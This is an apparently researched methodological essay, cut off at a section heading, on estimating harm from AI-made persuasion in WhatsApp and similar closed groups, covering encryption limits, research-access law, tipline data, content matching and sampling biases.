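# Measuring harm from AI-generated persuasion in closed messaging groups

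## What closed groups hide and what has to be measured

WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Viber are messaging apps that carry text, pictures, voice notes and video between individuals and within groups. WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta, is the largest. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, report that it has 2.78 billion monthly users and that more than 500 million people in India rely on it as their main means of communication. Groups of relatives, neighbours or fellow believers use these apps to share political news, medical advice and religious teaching. Outsiders cannot read these posts, and for the most part neither can the company that runs the app.

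Some of what reaches these groups is now AI persuasion, meaning an attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through content made by an AI system or conversation with one. The harm it does has several parts, most of which nobody can observe directly. Which parts leave a trace depends on how the apps work.

### How a message travels

In a one-to-one chat, the sender's phone encrypts the message, WhatsApp's servers pass it on, and the recipient's phone decrypts it. With this end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read the message, and the platform cannot. According to its privacy policy, WhatsApp (2026) deletes a message from its servers once it is delivered. For up to 30 days, it may store undelivered messages in encrypted form, as well as encrypted pictures and videos so that they can be forwarded faster.

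A group chat works the same way, with more recipients. WhatsApp allows up to 1,024 members in a group and lets administrators link up to 100 groups into a "community", according to the Partnership for Information and Democracy's *Identifying Solutions to Protect Information Integrity on Private Messaging Platforms* (2026). Only members can read the content of a closed group. A group is public if somebody has openly posted its joining link, so that anyone, including a researcher, can enter. Encryption is identical in both kinds of group, and a researcher who joins a public group becomes one of the recipients. Channels are one-way feeds in which an administrator posts updates to any number of followers, and WhatsApp does not encrypt them end to end.

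The other apps have different group size limits and encryption. Telegram allows groups of up to 200,000 people and uses end-to-end encryption only for calls and one-to-one "secret chats", so the company can read most of what its users write. A result from Telegram may therefore be weak evidence about WhatsApp.

Content moves between groups when members forward it. Until July 2018, a WhatsApp user could forward a message to up to 256 people, and the copies were not marked as forwarded. The company began to restrict forwarding after a series of mob lynchings in India linked to WhatsApp messages, according to MIT Technology Review. From January 2019, users everywhere could forward to only five chats at once, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018, later updated). A message at least five forwards away from its original sender now has a double arrow and the label "forwarded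 many times", and users can forward it to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported a 25% fall in forwards worldwide after the earlier limits.

The label is based on a score that counts how many times in a row people have forwarded a message, not how many people have read it. A joke gets the label if six cousins forward it one after another. If a campaign worker pastes one message by hand into 200 groups, all 200 copies have a score of zero.

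The label also covers only a small share of messages. Liu and colleagues analyzed about five million messages that users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had donated from their phones. Among the messages for which they list a forwarding score, about three quarters were not forwards and roughly 1.5% had reached the viral threshold of five. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes a tool for collecting such donations, reports a viral share of around 1% in both India and Brazil.

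Even within that slice, WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label is unreliable. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups for political discussion in Brazil. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times, 59% lacked the flag. They also found that users can easily get round the forwarding limits, for instance by saving a picture and posting it as new, which restarts the count. A study that samples only labelled messages will miss much viral material, and probably more where somebody is spreading it on purpose.

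### What the company can see

Encryption protects the content of messages but leaves much of the information around them exposed. According to its policy, WhatsApp can see group names, descriptions and pictures. It also collects the time, frequency and duration of a person's activity, their device and IP address (from which it estimates a general location), and contact information if they upload an address book. This is metadata, or information about communication rather than its content. When a user reports a message, the company also receives information from the reporter. *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation on WhatsApp as relying on metadata, account details, unencrypted profile images, user reports and the work of group administrators.

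No view count exists for content that spreads through closed groups, so Meta is not withholding one. Meta's *Data dictionary* for researchers defines a view on Facebook as a post being fully visible, or covering at least half the height of the screen, for 250 milliseconds. Meta can log this because its servers can identify the post they sent. To do the same for a rumour in WhatsApp groups, a server would have to match a picture arriving on one phone with the same picture that reached another phone an hour earlier, but it handles both only in encrypted form. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public groups in the Venezuelan refugee crisis, points out that the app also does not link a forward back to the original message. Senders may be able to see who has read their own message, but not how many people see the content once it is forwarded to other chats. Liu and colleagues conclude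 that nobody, including WhatsApp, can fully track a message's path.

### What European law opens to researchers

The European Union has the most ambitious rules on research access to platform data, but they don't cover private chats. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. WhatsApp's channels had 51.7 million in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). The European Commission designated WhatsApp on that basis on 26 January 2026, and the extra duties applied from mid-May. Its announcement, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), explicitly excludes private messages, voice notes and calls from the definition of an online platform.

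Article 40 of the act gives researchers two routes to platform data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Under paragraph 12, independent researchers can obtain data that is publicly accessible on the platform. Under paragraph 4, "vetted" researchers at research institutions can apply for non-public data through a national regulator, which has 80 working days to send the platform a reasoned request or explain why it cannot. This second route opened on 29 October 2025. The platform may ask the regulator to amend a request if it has no access to the data itself, and encryption is an accepted reason for lacking access. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) lists legal, technical and organisational barriers that still hinder such work. As Alphonso and colleagues note, the law also covers only research on systemic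 risks inside the EU, so it is of little help to someone studying India or Brazil.

Researchers can already study WhatsApp channels through the Meta Content Library, which includes channels that are verified or have at least 100 followers and excludes personal chats. According to Meta's *Guide to WhatsApp channel update data*, researchers can access only the last 30 days of updates, so anyone who starts after an election cannot retrieve updates from most of the campaign. The library gives reaction and forward counts for each update and a follower count for each channel, but the listed fields do not include views, and the data do not show where updates were forwarded.

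The act is unclear about large or open groups. Recital 14 exempts communication among a finite number of people, and a group whose joining link anyone can find does not fit that description well. ILP Lab (2025), a law and policy laboratory, studied the problem for the Dutch consumer and market regulator and found ambiguity over when a group service counts as a platform. Resolving this ambiguity would change the company's legal duties, but the company still could not read encrypted messages.

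### Three forms of AI persuasion

What a researcher can hope to find also depends on how the AI comes into it.

The most familiar form is forwarded synthetic media, which is images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered, such as a cloned voice of a candidate conceding defeat. Because copies resemble one another, researchers can trace them across the groups in a sample using a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes, crops or recompresses an image. Distinguishing synthetic media from cheapfakes is difficult. Cheapfakes are misleading media made without AI, by simple editing, a false caption or removal from context.

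AI-written text that people post as their own leaves much less evidence of its origin. The Partnership for Information and Democracy describes networks of fake identities that join many groups and post identical content to create an appearance of consensus. The identical posts also make such a network detectable. With a language model, the same operator can have every account make the point in different words. Matching posts then won't reveal their origin, and reading a single message usually won't either.

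The third form is an AI agent that converses. It might pose as a member of a group, or it might talk to people one at a time through a business account, a type of account the Partnership identifies as a channel for bulk political messaging. There may be no item to forward or fingerprint, because each person is exposed to a whole conversation that differs from everyone else's. If that conversation takes place in a one-to-one chat, a sample of groups contains no sign of it. Whoever runs the agent has the transcripts. Openly declared assistants are only partly hidden, since their operator is known. Duong (2026) reports in *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* that using WhatsApp's built-in chatbot now sends usage and log information to Meta.

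### The harms at issue

False belief is the most common outcome in research, but on its own it is the least harmful. It matters mainly because of what people do next. They may vote differently, stay at home or refuse a vaccine. Liu and colleagues cite research on Facebook which found that reports implying vaccines were harmful, but not flagged by fact-checkers, made people less willing to get vaccinated. People may also send money to a fraudster, and WhatsApp's own policy mentions scams that direct people to a WhatsApp number. Some may turn violent. In India, false rumours spread on WhatsApp about child kidnappers led to the deaths of more than two dozen people.

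Evidence connecting these outcomes to messages varies widely in quality. The Partnership cites a survey in nine countries in which 52% of messaging-app users said that political content from strangers had influenced their opinions "significantly" or "somewhat". Respondents were judging the causes of their own opinions, and the figure includes no comparison with similar people who received no such content.

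General distrust is a different kind of harm. Someone who has heard that any recording might be fake may stop believing real ones, even without having seen anything made by AI. Counting AI-made items can't capture this harm, so it needs a separate measure.

### The measurement chain

For the other harms, the quantity to estimate is a product of four factors, minus the same product in a world without the AI-made content:

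**Harm = (N × E × b × h) − (N₀ × E₀ × b₀ × h₀)**

*N* is the number of people who see at least one item of the kind in question. *E* is the average number of exposures for each of them, where an exposure is one person seeing one item, not just receiving it. *b* is the average change in belief or behaviour that one exposure causes. *h* is the harm that follows from each changed belief or act. The terms with a zero describe what people would have seen and believed if the AI-made content had not existed.

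In a hypothetical case, someone uses AI to clone the voice of a popular local doctor and sends voice notes to a city's parent groups, warning that the measles vaccine causes seizures. Twenty thousand parents hear the notes, three each on average, which makes 60,000 exposures. If one exposure in 500 leads a parent to skip a child's vaccination, 120 children go unvaccinated. If one skipped vaccination in 100 leads to a hospital admission, the expected harm is 1.2 admissions.

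Now suppose voice cloning did not exist and the same person typed the rumour instead. It reaches 15,000 parents twice each and persuades them in one of every 600 exposures, so 50 children miss the vaccine and the expected harm is 0.5 admissions. The harm due to AI is the difference between the two cases, 70 missed vaccinations and 0.7 admissions, or a little over half the total from the first calculation.

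Each factor can be mismeasured in its own way. Estimates of *N* and *E* can be too high when analysts rely on group sizes. Liu and colleagues estimate how many people a type of message affects by combining the number of groups it passes through with the sizes of those groups. This is a reasonable measure of how widely the message is delivered, but many members of a group with 400 unread messages will never open the voice note, and a parent in three of the groups is counted three times unless the analyst corrects for the overlap.

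The per-exposure effect has to be an average over the exposures that actually occur. Suppose an experiment on ordinary parents finds one missed vaccination per 500 exposures, but half of the 60,000 exposures in the city fall on parents who had already decided against the vaccine and whom the notes cannot influence. The true total is then 60 missed vaccinations, not 120, even though the experiment's estimate was correct for the parents it studied. The formula also assumes that the third voice note has as much effect as the first. It may have less, because the listener has already made up their mind, or more, because repetition makes the claim familiar.

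*h* must start from the outcome that *b* measures. If an experiment measures belief in the rumour, a figure for hospital admissions can't be applied without first estimating how often that belief leads to skipped vaccination. The formula works even less well for votes and violence. A few hundred changed votes can decide a close election but won't affect the result of a lopsided one. A lynching needs a crowd, so the average effect on one reader is little help in estimating how likely a lynching is. Each harm also needs a separate calculation because the harms are measured in different units.

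Estimates of AI harm can easily omit the counterfactual. Omitting it amounts to assuming that nothing would have taken the AI content's place. The Indian kidnapping rumours preceded today's generative AI, so fabricated images and recordings often have a close substitute. The assumption is more defensible for conversing agents, since few campaigns could afford to pay staff to argue individually with 20,000 parents. The net harm can even be negative if the AI-made item displaces something more damaging.

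Multiplying the four factors also multiplies their errors. If each factor is twice its true value, their product is sixteen times its true value.

### Four different prevalences

Prevalence is the share of a specified set that has a given property, and much confusion about AI content comes from not specifying the set. In a hypothetical week, the groups of 2,000 people carry 1,000 distinct items, 20 of them made by AI.

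| What is counted | Total | AI-made | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, each counted once | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Shares, every posting or forward | 5,000 | 300 | 6% |
| Views, one person seeing one item | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
| People who saw at least one | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |

All four percentages describe the same week. AI-made items account for a larger percentage of forwards than of items because members forwarded them more often than average. Their percentage of views is lower than their percentage of forwards because few people saw many of those forwards. The percentage of people is the largest because it includes anyone who saw even one AI-made item.

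Prevalence among people is also the figure that the other three constrain least. If the 3,000 views come from 200 enthusiasts who see 15 AI-made items each, prevalence among people is 10%. If the views are spread as evenly as possible, they reach all 2,000 people, and it is 100%. Prevalence among views is 3% in both cases. Real exposure can be very uneven. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which 1% of users encountered 80% of the false information.

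Published figures do not always make clear what a percentage is a share of. The Partnership reports that 17% of links shared in a sample of far-right Brazilian WhatsApp groups contained disinformation, and that the sample held 480 unique links. The 17% could be a share of those 480 links or of all the times members posted them, and the two percentages might differ widely.

The chain requires the last two rows of the table. Prevalence among people gives *N*, and dividing the number of views of AI-made messages by *N* gives *E*, here 3,000 over 500, or six exposures each. Most ways of collecting messages supply only the first two rows. A tipline, a number to which users forward suspicious messages for fact-checking, yields items, and a sample of groups yields items and shares. Measuring people and views also requires evidence of who opened what. Donated messages alone don't provide this, because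 they show what arrived on a phone but not what its owner saw.

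## Running a tipline and reading its data

A tipline lets fact-checkers see messages from closed groups without joining them, because members who doubt a message can forward it. PROTO, an Indian media organisation, ran one on WhatsApp during India's 2019 general election in a project named Checkpoint. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) reports that WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on the app by late 2021. A tip shows that at least one person received an item and thought it worth checking, but not how many others received it. People who believed the item had little reason to send it in.

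### From advertisement to reply

A tipline's operator first has to advertise its number, and how they do so shapes the data. PROTO publicised Checkpoint through the press and a Facebook campaign, asking for potentially misleading content about the election. The advertising was heaviest in Hindi and English, and WhatsApp did not prompt users to send tips. Of the distinct text messages that Kazemi and colleagues could confirm contained checkable claims, 47% were in Hindi, 35% in English, and only about 2% each in Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. Those percentages partly reflect the languages Indians use and partly where PROTO advertised, and the tips alone can't show how much each contributed.

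*How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes a WhatsApp bot that five fact-checking organisations and the technology non-profit Meedan ran with Brazil's election authority in 2022. LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan and Japan, has a single official account for tips. A single account spares users from choosing a fact-checker, but an official partner may put off people who distrust the authorities, and those people may well receive different rumours from other users.

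Any percentage calculated from tips depends heavily on whether the analyst first removed spam and other irrelevant messages. Kazemi and colleagues had a journalist label the 559 groups of similar texts that contained at least five distinct messages. Only 257 groups contained a claim that a fact-checker could check. Another 114 were advertising or spam, 177 were messages to the tipline itself, such as complaints that an answer had not come, and 11 mixed unrelated messages. The Indian government's fact-checking unit, whose remit is claims about the central government, had received 79,259 relevant queries and 196,379 that it judged not relevant by 31 July 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB, 2026). About 71% of what people sent was therefore outside its remit.

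Next, software groups near-duplicates and compares them with existing fact-checks. If it finds a match, the sender gets an answer immediately. Otherwise, a fact-checker investigates and replies. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, found that answering a new claim took 2.92 days on average. In the Checkpoint data, half the tips about a claim arrived within an average of five hours and 90% within 128 hours, a little over five days. These figures come from different elections, so the comparison is rough, but most people who ask about a new claim seem to do so before an answer is ready.

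An analyst should not treat the date of the fact-check as the end of exposure either. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) found that members of public groups in India and Brazil kept sharing misinformation widely after fact-checkers had debunked it.

The last step, releasing the data, involves a trade-off between privacy and usefulness to researchers. The person who sends a tip has agreed to share it, but whoever wrote the message has not, and it may contain names or phone numbers. Tattle's *Responsible Data Collection and Sharing from Closed Messaging Apps*, guidance from an Indian group that builds tools against online harm, suggests that researchers consider restricted access instead of open publication. Shahi and Hale worked under restricted access. They received the text of each tip, its date and time,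 the linked fact-check and an anonymous identifier for the sender, and agreed to report only aggregates and to name no organisation. Without the identifier, they could not have told fifty tips sent by one person from one tip each sent by fifty people. However, it did not allow them to interview senders or link tips to opinion polls, so they could not find out how the senders differed from everyone else.

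### How software decides that two tips are the same

Exact matching fails quickly on WhatsApp, where a picture loses quality each time someone screenshots or recompresses it. Kazemi and colleagues used PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook developed. PDQ shrinks the image and computes a 16-by-16 grid of numbers describing its broad pattern of light and dark. It then writes a 1 for each number above the grid's median and a 0 for each of the others, producing a string of 256 bits. To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ (the Hamming distance). Kazemi and colleagues treated images as similar if the distance was below 31, so at least 226 of the 256 bits had to agree.

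The hash is 256 bits long, but their paper gives its length as 64 bits, probably because people usually write the 256 bits as 64 hexadecimal characters. Anyone reusing the threshold needs the right length. If the bits of two unrelated images agreed only by chance, 64-bit hashes would differ in 32 places on average, and a threshold of 31 would match more than a third of unrelated pairs. With 256 bits, the average difference would be 128 places, and a chance match below 31 would be extremely unlikely. Hashes of real images are less random than this, and very plain images give unreliable hashes, but the threshold is sensible at the correct length.

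Text needs a different method, because people retype, translate and add to what they forward. A sentence-embedding model converts each message into a list of numbers, or vector, and its developers train it to give messages with similar meanings similar vectors. The software then computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**:

**cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)**

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Kazemi and colleagues used a model trained on English and six Indian languages and counted two messages as a match at 0.9 or above. At that threshold, the model had an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1. F1 combines the share of declared matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the model finds. The score averaged 0.85 for English and Hindi. Overlap between text collections is therefore less certain than overlap between image collections,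 especially in the smaller languages.

Grouping adds another source of error. The software compared each new text with all earlier ones and added it to the group of its closest match if their similarity was at least 0.9. A group can therefore grow into a chain in which each message resembles the next but the first and last do not resemble each other. To test for this, the journalist looked at the most typical message in each group, the least typical and one chosen at random, and found that all three made the same claim in 98% of groups. This is good evidence that the software seldom merged different claims, but the test could not show how often it split one claim across several groups, because each of those groups would have passed.

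Embeddings cope better with AI-generated text than hashes do with AI-generated images. If someone has a language model reword a rumour for every posting, the versions still mean the same thing, so embeddings should cluster most of them together. But if someone generates a new picture with a different composition for each group, the hashes will not match, and the analyst will count one campaign as many rare items.

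### What the Checkpoint tipline caught

Checkpoint received 157,995 messages between 1 March and 30 June 2019. Of these, 82,676 were distinct, made up of 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links. Kazemi and colleagues compared them with 668,829 texts and about 1.3 million images that Garimella and another researcher had collected over the same months from more than 5,000 public groups discussing Indian politics. Their main results use different sets as denominators:

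| Set | Share found in the other source |
|---|---|
| Images shared over 100 times in the public groups | 67% were also on the tipline |
| Texts shared over 100 times in the public groups | 23% were also on the tipline |
| All 23,597 groups of similar images on the tipline | 25% were also in the public groups |
| 257 groups of similar tipline texts with checkable claims | 93% were also in the public groups |

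The 67% is the most encouraging result for using tips as a warning system. If an image was spreading widely in political groups, the tipline had probably received it. Coverage rose with the number of shares, so the figure does not apply to less widely shared images. For texts, the tipline's figure was 23%. By comparison, what fact-checkers had found by themselves, measured by published fact-checks and the tweets they cited, matched only 12 of 119 popular texts from the public groups, or 10%. If the 23% is also out of 119, it is about 27 texts, a small number for estimating a general coverage rate. Some popular texts were presumably greetings or advertisements that nobody would think to check.

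The last two rows seem to contradict each other because the text figure covers only claims that people had sent in at least five different wordings, whereas the image figure includes pictures that a single person sent once. A claim with many versions is much more likely to appear in any other collection.

Kazemi and colleagues take the 75% of image groups without a match as a sign that the tipline also captured material from small groups and one-to-one chats. This is plausible, and such material is the most valuable part of the collection for studying closed groups. But the 75% does not estimate how much circulates only in private, because an unmatched image may have spread in public groups outside the sample, or in a version too heavily edited for the hash to recognise. Some senders may also have found their images on Facebook.

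The tipline was also fast, especially for popular images. About half of the images found in both sources appeared in the public groups first, but of the 10% shared most in those groups, about 80% reached the tipline first. One explanation is that popular rumours spread in private chats before they reach large groups. The limited sample of public groups could also account for some of the tipline's lead, because an image may have circulated for days in groups that nobody was monitoring.

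The study also found that only 38.9% of image shares in the public groups came after the image had reached the tipline. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that half the images, and most of the popular ones, reached the tipline before they first appeared in the groups, since all the group shares of those images came afterwards. The two results would fit together more easily if the 38.9% covered shares of all images posted in the groups, including those that nobody sent to the tipline, but the paper describes the calculation as limited to images found in both sources. Anyone using the figure to predict how much sharing a fast reply could prevent would need to resolve this first.

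The study also predates the spread of generative AI. The three most submitted images were all cheapfakes or close to it: an old government circular presented as new, a photograph with a false claim about Pakistani flags at a rally, and doctored screenshots of a television programme. A tipline would cover popular AI-made images as well as it covered these only if people doubted them as readily.

### Who sends tips, and what they never suspect

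An item becomes a tip only if someone opens it, doubts it, knows the tipline's number and takes the trouble to forward it. The number of tips about an item is its number of views multiplied by its tip rate, the proportion of views that lead to a tip. Measuring harm requires the number of views. The tip rate is usually unknown, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for AI-made and other items.

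If AI-made items account for a share *p* of views, and viewers are *k* times as likely to report them as other items, their share of tips is

**AI share of tips = kp / (kp + 1 − p)**

Suppose that *p*, the share of viewed items that are fake, is 3%. Fakes make up 24% of tips if they are clumsy and viewers report them ten times as often as other items, but only 1.5% if they are convincing and viewers report them half as often. Exposure is the same in both cases. Trends in tips can mislead for the same reason. As voice cloning improves, listeners may report fewer clones while hearing more of them, and a week of news coverage about deepfakes may prompt people to report many genuine recordings.

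Some kinds of AI persuasion hardly ever produce a tip. People seldom ask a tipline to check something that confirms what they already think. A member of a prayer group who reads a neighbour's post about a vaccine has no reason to wonder whether a language model wrote it. Someone who argues with an AI agent over several evenings could send in a screenshot, but won't want to if the agent is convincing. Tips are therefore most informative about forwarded synthetic media, particularly badly made or implausible items, and least informative about conversations with AI agents.

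Shahi and Hale's study of the 2021 Indian state elections offers some evidence about the people who write to tiplines. They obtained data from Ekta, a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organisations that each had a WhatsApp tipline. They kept only text tips that a fact-checker had handled, in languages with at least 100 such tips. After cleaning, this left 580 tips from 451 users: 271 in English, 199 in Hindi and 110 in Telugu. The elections coincided with India's second wave of COVID-19, and 215 tips were about the disease, 143 about the elections and 222 about neither.

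Even in this filtered set, most tips received no verdict. Fact-checkers rated 105 tips false, 33 partially false and 58 true. They put the remaining 384, about 66%, in a category for requests that were out of scope, inconclusive or too vague to check. Tips rated wholly or partly false made up 24% of the set and 70% of those with a verdict, but neither figure measures the share of misinformation in Indian WhatsApp groups.

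No user in the data wrote to two organisations, and Shahi and Hale infer that each organisation has its own audience. The inference is weaker than it sounds because only 59 users sent more than one tip, and only they could have been found writing to two organisations. Even if one in twenty repeat senders used a second tipline, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none among 59. The data also leave out videos and any texts that no fact-checker got round to, so a second tip of either kind would have been missed. Overlap between the audiences is probably small, which is a reason to pool several tiplines when looking for items, but pooling won't remove the bias towards people who doubt what they read and know whom to ask.

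### A tipline for suspected deepfakes

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) is India's closest equivalent to a tipline dedicated to AI persuasion. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and media organisations, launched it with support from Meta in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the general election. According to Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024), users can forward voice notes and videos to find out whether AI made all or part of them. The unit does not accept still images.

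Raina (2024), the unit's head, describes the procedure in *Year of elections*, an article for the World Economic Forum. Staff review every file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, they send the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who asked. It also passes on its partners' fact-checks, but its own task is to establish whether a recording is authentic, not whether a claim is true.

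The unit sorts files into four categories: deepfake, cheapfake, manipulated and AI-generated. These do not match the usual distinction between synthetic media and cheapfakes. According to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's *Who are we?*, a cheapfake can involve limited use of AI, and a manipulated file can be made with either AI or simple editing. AI-generated content need not mislead anyone. Raina reports that during the 2024 election the unit saw fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic audio tracks, and many cheapfakes that combined an AI voice with visuals made without generative AI. A researcher who counted only the files labelled "deepfake" would therefore miss a cloned voice laid over real footage, which may be just as persuasive, but counting all four categories would include clips that someone had merely slowed down.

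The three-tool rule also affects the count, because a fake that only two tools detect goes no further. The rule does protect the experts' time and reduce false alarms. Raina notes that tools have particular trouble with AI speech when it is mixed with background noise or music, and voice notes are common on WhatsApp. Re-recorded audio is even harder to assess because re-recording destroys traces that detectors rely on. Tech Policy Press' *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* describes a request to analyze an alleged WhatsApp conversation of Evo Morales, the former Bolivian president, in which the analysts received a recording of the audio playing on another device. The files that have spread furthest through closed groups may therefore be the least likely to get a firm verdict.

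The share of the unit's files found to contain AI can't be used as an estimate of prevalence. The unit asks for suspected AI, so the public sends only what it has already picked out, and fact-checking partners such as BOOM likewise pass on clips they already suspect. The files include no still images or text, which are probably the easiest forms to produce. Each distinct file also counts once, however many people saw it. AI shares among published fact-checks are further affected by what editors choose to check. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives a share of 20.5% for BOOM in 2025, and *What's the harm?* (2026), an analysis by the British fact-checker Full Fact, gives nearly a quarter for October 2026.

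Few figures on the unit's intake have been published. Raina said it had reviewed "hundreds" of distinct audio and video files by August 2024. Tattle built the unit's software, and its *Annual Report* for March 2024 to February 2025 puts the number of people who had used the chatbot at over 10,000, including fact-checkers, but does not break this down into tips and verdicts. Tattle's news log records that the tipline grew from four languages to seven in December 2024, adding Urdu, Marathi and Bengali (Tattle, 2026). A rise in tips after that date could simply come from speakers of the added languages.

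Better data may become available. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) reports that the group has organised and documented the unit's dataset for public release. Tattle had to merge several sources with mismatched fields, and it warns that detection tools can give contradictory results on the same file. The dataset would be most useful if it kept those disagreements, because researchers could then calculate how the AI share changes when a positive verdict requires two tools rather than four. Recording whether each file came from the public or from a fact-checker would also help.

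Staffing can also distort trends. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that fact-checkers in many countries lost income when Meta began to withdraw from its fact-checking programme in January 2025. If a tipline confirms fewer AI fakes than the year before, fewer may have circulated, or the tipline may have had fewer people to check them.

### How somebody can flood a tipline

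Anyone can write to a tipline, and Kazemi and colleagues note that malicious users could poison the dataset or overwhelm the service. They suggest menus that slow senders down and a limit on requests per user.

A per-user limit works against one account sending the same file a thousand times, but less well against a crowd. Each of Checkpoint's three most submitted images came from at least 60 different users. A party could have brought a rival's advertisement to about that level by asking a hundred volunteers to forward it, and each volunteer would have stayed well within any reasonable limit. The aim might be to have fact-checkers denounce the advertisement, to make a minor rumour look like a national one, or just to keep staff busy while something else spreads.

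Counting distinct senders as well as messages reveals attacks in which a few accounts send many tips. A sudden spike is weak evidence of an attack, because genuine tips about a claim also come in a burst, with half of them arriving in about five hours. It is more suspicious when many first-time senders submit the same file within minutes, but a single post in a large group can innocently produce the same pattern. The safest way to estimate harm is to use tip counts only for deciding which items to investigate, and to measure how far those items spread using a separate source, so that a flood of tips wastes effort but doesn't inflate the estimate.

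### Estimating what neither source caught

With two incomplete collections of the same thing, it is tempting to estimate the total by capture-recapture. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake. With *n₁* fish in the first catch, *n₂* in the second and *m* in both, the estimated total is

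**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Checkpoint supplies all three numbers. The tipline had 23,597 groups of similar images, the public groups had 977,246 distinct images, and 5,811 of the tipline's groups had a match:

**23,597 × 977,246 / 5,811 ≈ 3.97 million**

Four million images circulating on Indian WhatsApp during the election sounds reasonable, but the number means very little.

First, the two figures use different units. The tipline figure counts groups of near-duplicates, while the public-group figure counts every distinct file, so five crops of one photograph count once on the tipline and five times in the public groups. Grouping reduced the tipline's 34,655 distinct images to 23,597. The same proportional reduction would bring the public-group count to about 665,000 and lower the estimate to 2.7 million. The true reduction is probably larger, since a collection nearly thirty times the size will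 contain more variants of each picture.

Fixing the units would leave a worse problem. The formula works only if an item's presence in one source does not make its presence in the other more likely. On WhatsApp it does, because popular images have many chances of entering both. In a hypothetical set of a million images, 10,000 are popular and have a 60% chance of entering each source, and the other 990,000 have a 1% chance. Each source then collects 6,000 popular images and 9,900 obscure ones, or 15,900 in total. The overlap is 3,600 popular images and 99 obscure ones, or 3,699. The formula gives 15,900 × 15,900 / 3,699, or about 68,000, but the true total is a million, nearly fifteen times as large.

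In general, if *p₁* and *p₂* are an item's chances of entering the two sources, the method returns approximately

**true total / (1 + Cov(p₁, p₂) / (p̄₁ p̄₂))**

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two chances rise and fall together across items, and the bars denote averages. When popularity raises both, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. Members of public groups who forward pictures from those groups to the tipline push it lower still. Matching errors can work in the other direction, because each true match that the hash misses makes the overlap smaller and the estimate larger. Nobody knows the size of any of these errors for Checkpoint, so one cannot even treat four million as a safe minimum.

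In the invented example, estimating the popular and obscure images separately gives the correct totals: 6,000 × 6,000 / 3,600, or 10,000, for the popular ones and 9,900 × 9,900 / 99, or 990,000, for the obscure ones. With real data, the analyst would have to know how popular each image was across all of WhatsApp, including the three quarters of tipline image groups that never appeared in the public sample. The number of people who sent an image in is a possible substitute, but it reflects suspicion as well as popularity. A third source, such as donated messages, would let the analyst estimate some of the dependence between the other two. Adding sources doesn't help with images that had no chance of entering any of them, such as a picture that stays within one family and that nobody there doubts.

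The population being estimated is also poorly defined. Checkpoint asked for misleading election content, while the public groups discussed politics, and images entered and left circulation throughout the four months. Even a correct total would only give the number of items, not how often people viewed them.

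## Sampling public groups

A researcher who joins a public group receives everything members post there, whereas a tipline receives only the messages that someone doubted enough to send in. The researcher can also count how often each item appears. But this method misses the many conversations people hold in groups whose links aren't advertised.

### From a link to a dataset

All WhatsApp group invite links begin with the same web address, so researchers can find them through a search engine, on social media or on websites that list groups. In *WhatsApp, Doc?*, Garimella and Tyson (2018) published a method that many later studies adapted. They found 2,500 links, picked 200 at random and used a script to join the groups through WhatsApp's web version. Twenty-two of the groups had disappeared or were inactive, and the other 178 yielded about 454,000 messages in six months.

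Garimella and Tyson copied the messages from the database that WhatsApp keeps on each user's phone. They replaced each phone number with an identifier, kept only the country code, and left the message text out of the public dataset. A random identifier is safer than a plain hash of the phone number, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers and anyone with a good graphics card could hash them all and find the match, unless the researchers had added a secret key. Neither random identifiers nor hashes remove names that people typed into the messages.

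Groups drop out of the sample at every step, and the losses are not random. The search in *Analyzing and characterizing political discussions in WhatsApp public groups* (2018) returned 21,350 links, of which 13,525 still worked. The researchers had limited time and phone numbers, so they joined 127 groups and kept the 81 with at least 64 members. In the Venezuelan study, *Networks in a World Unknown*, about 80 of 280 links failed, mostly because the groups' owners had revoked them. *Automating Data Collection from Public WhatsApp Groups* (Micallef, Ahamad and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1,200 groups for 18 months with four phones. WhatsApp temporarily banned accounts that joined too many groups quickly, many groups were full, and some moderators removed members who never posted.

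The groups that remain in the sample have open invite links, room for new members, and moderators who let strangers stay without posting. Spammers and campaign accounts can probably stay in these groups more easily too, so the sample may overstate how much coordinated material circulates.

### Choices that shape the sample

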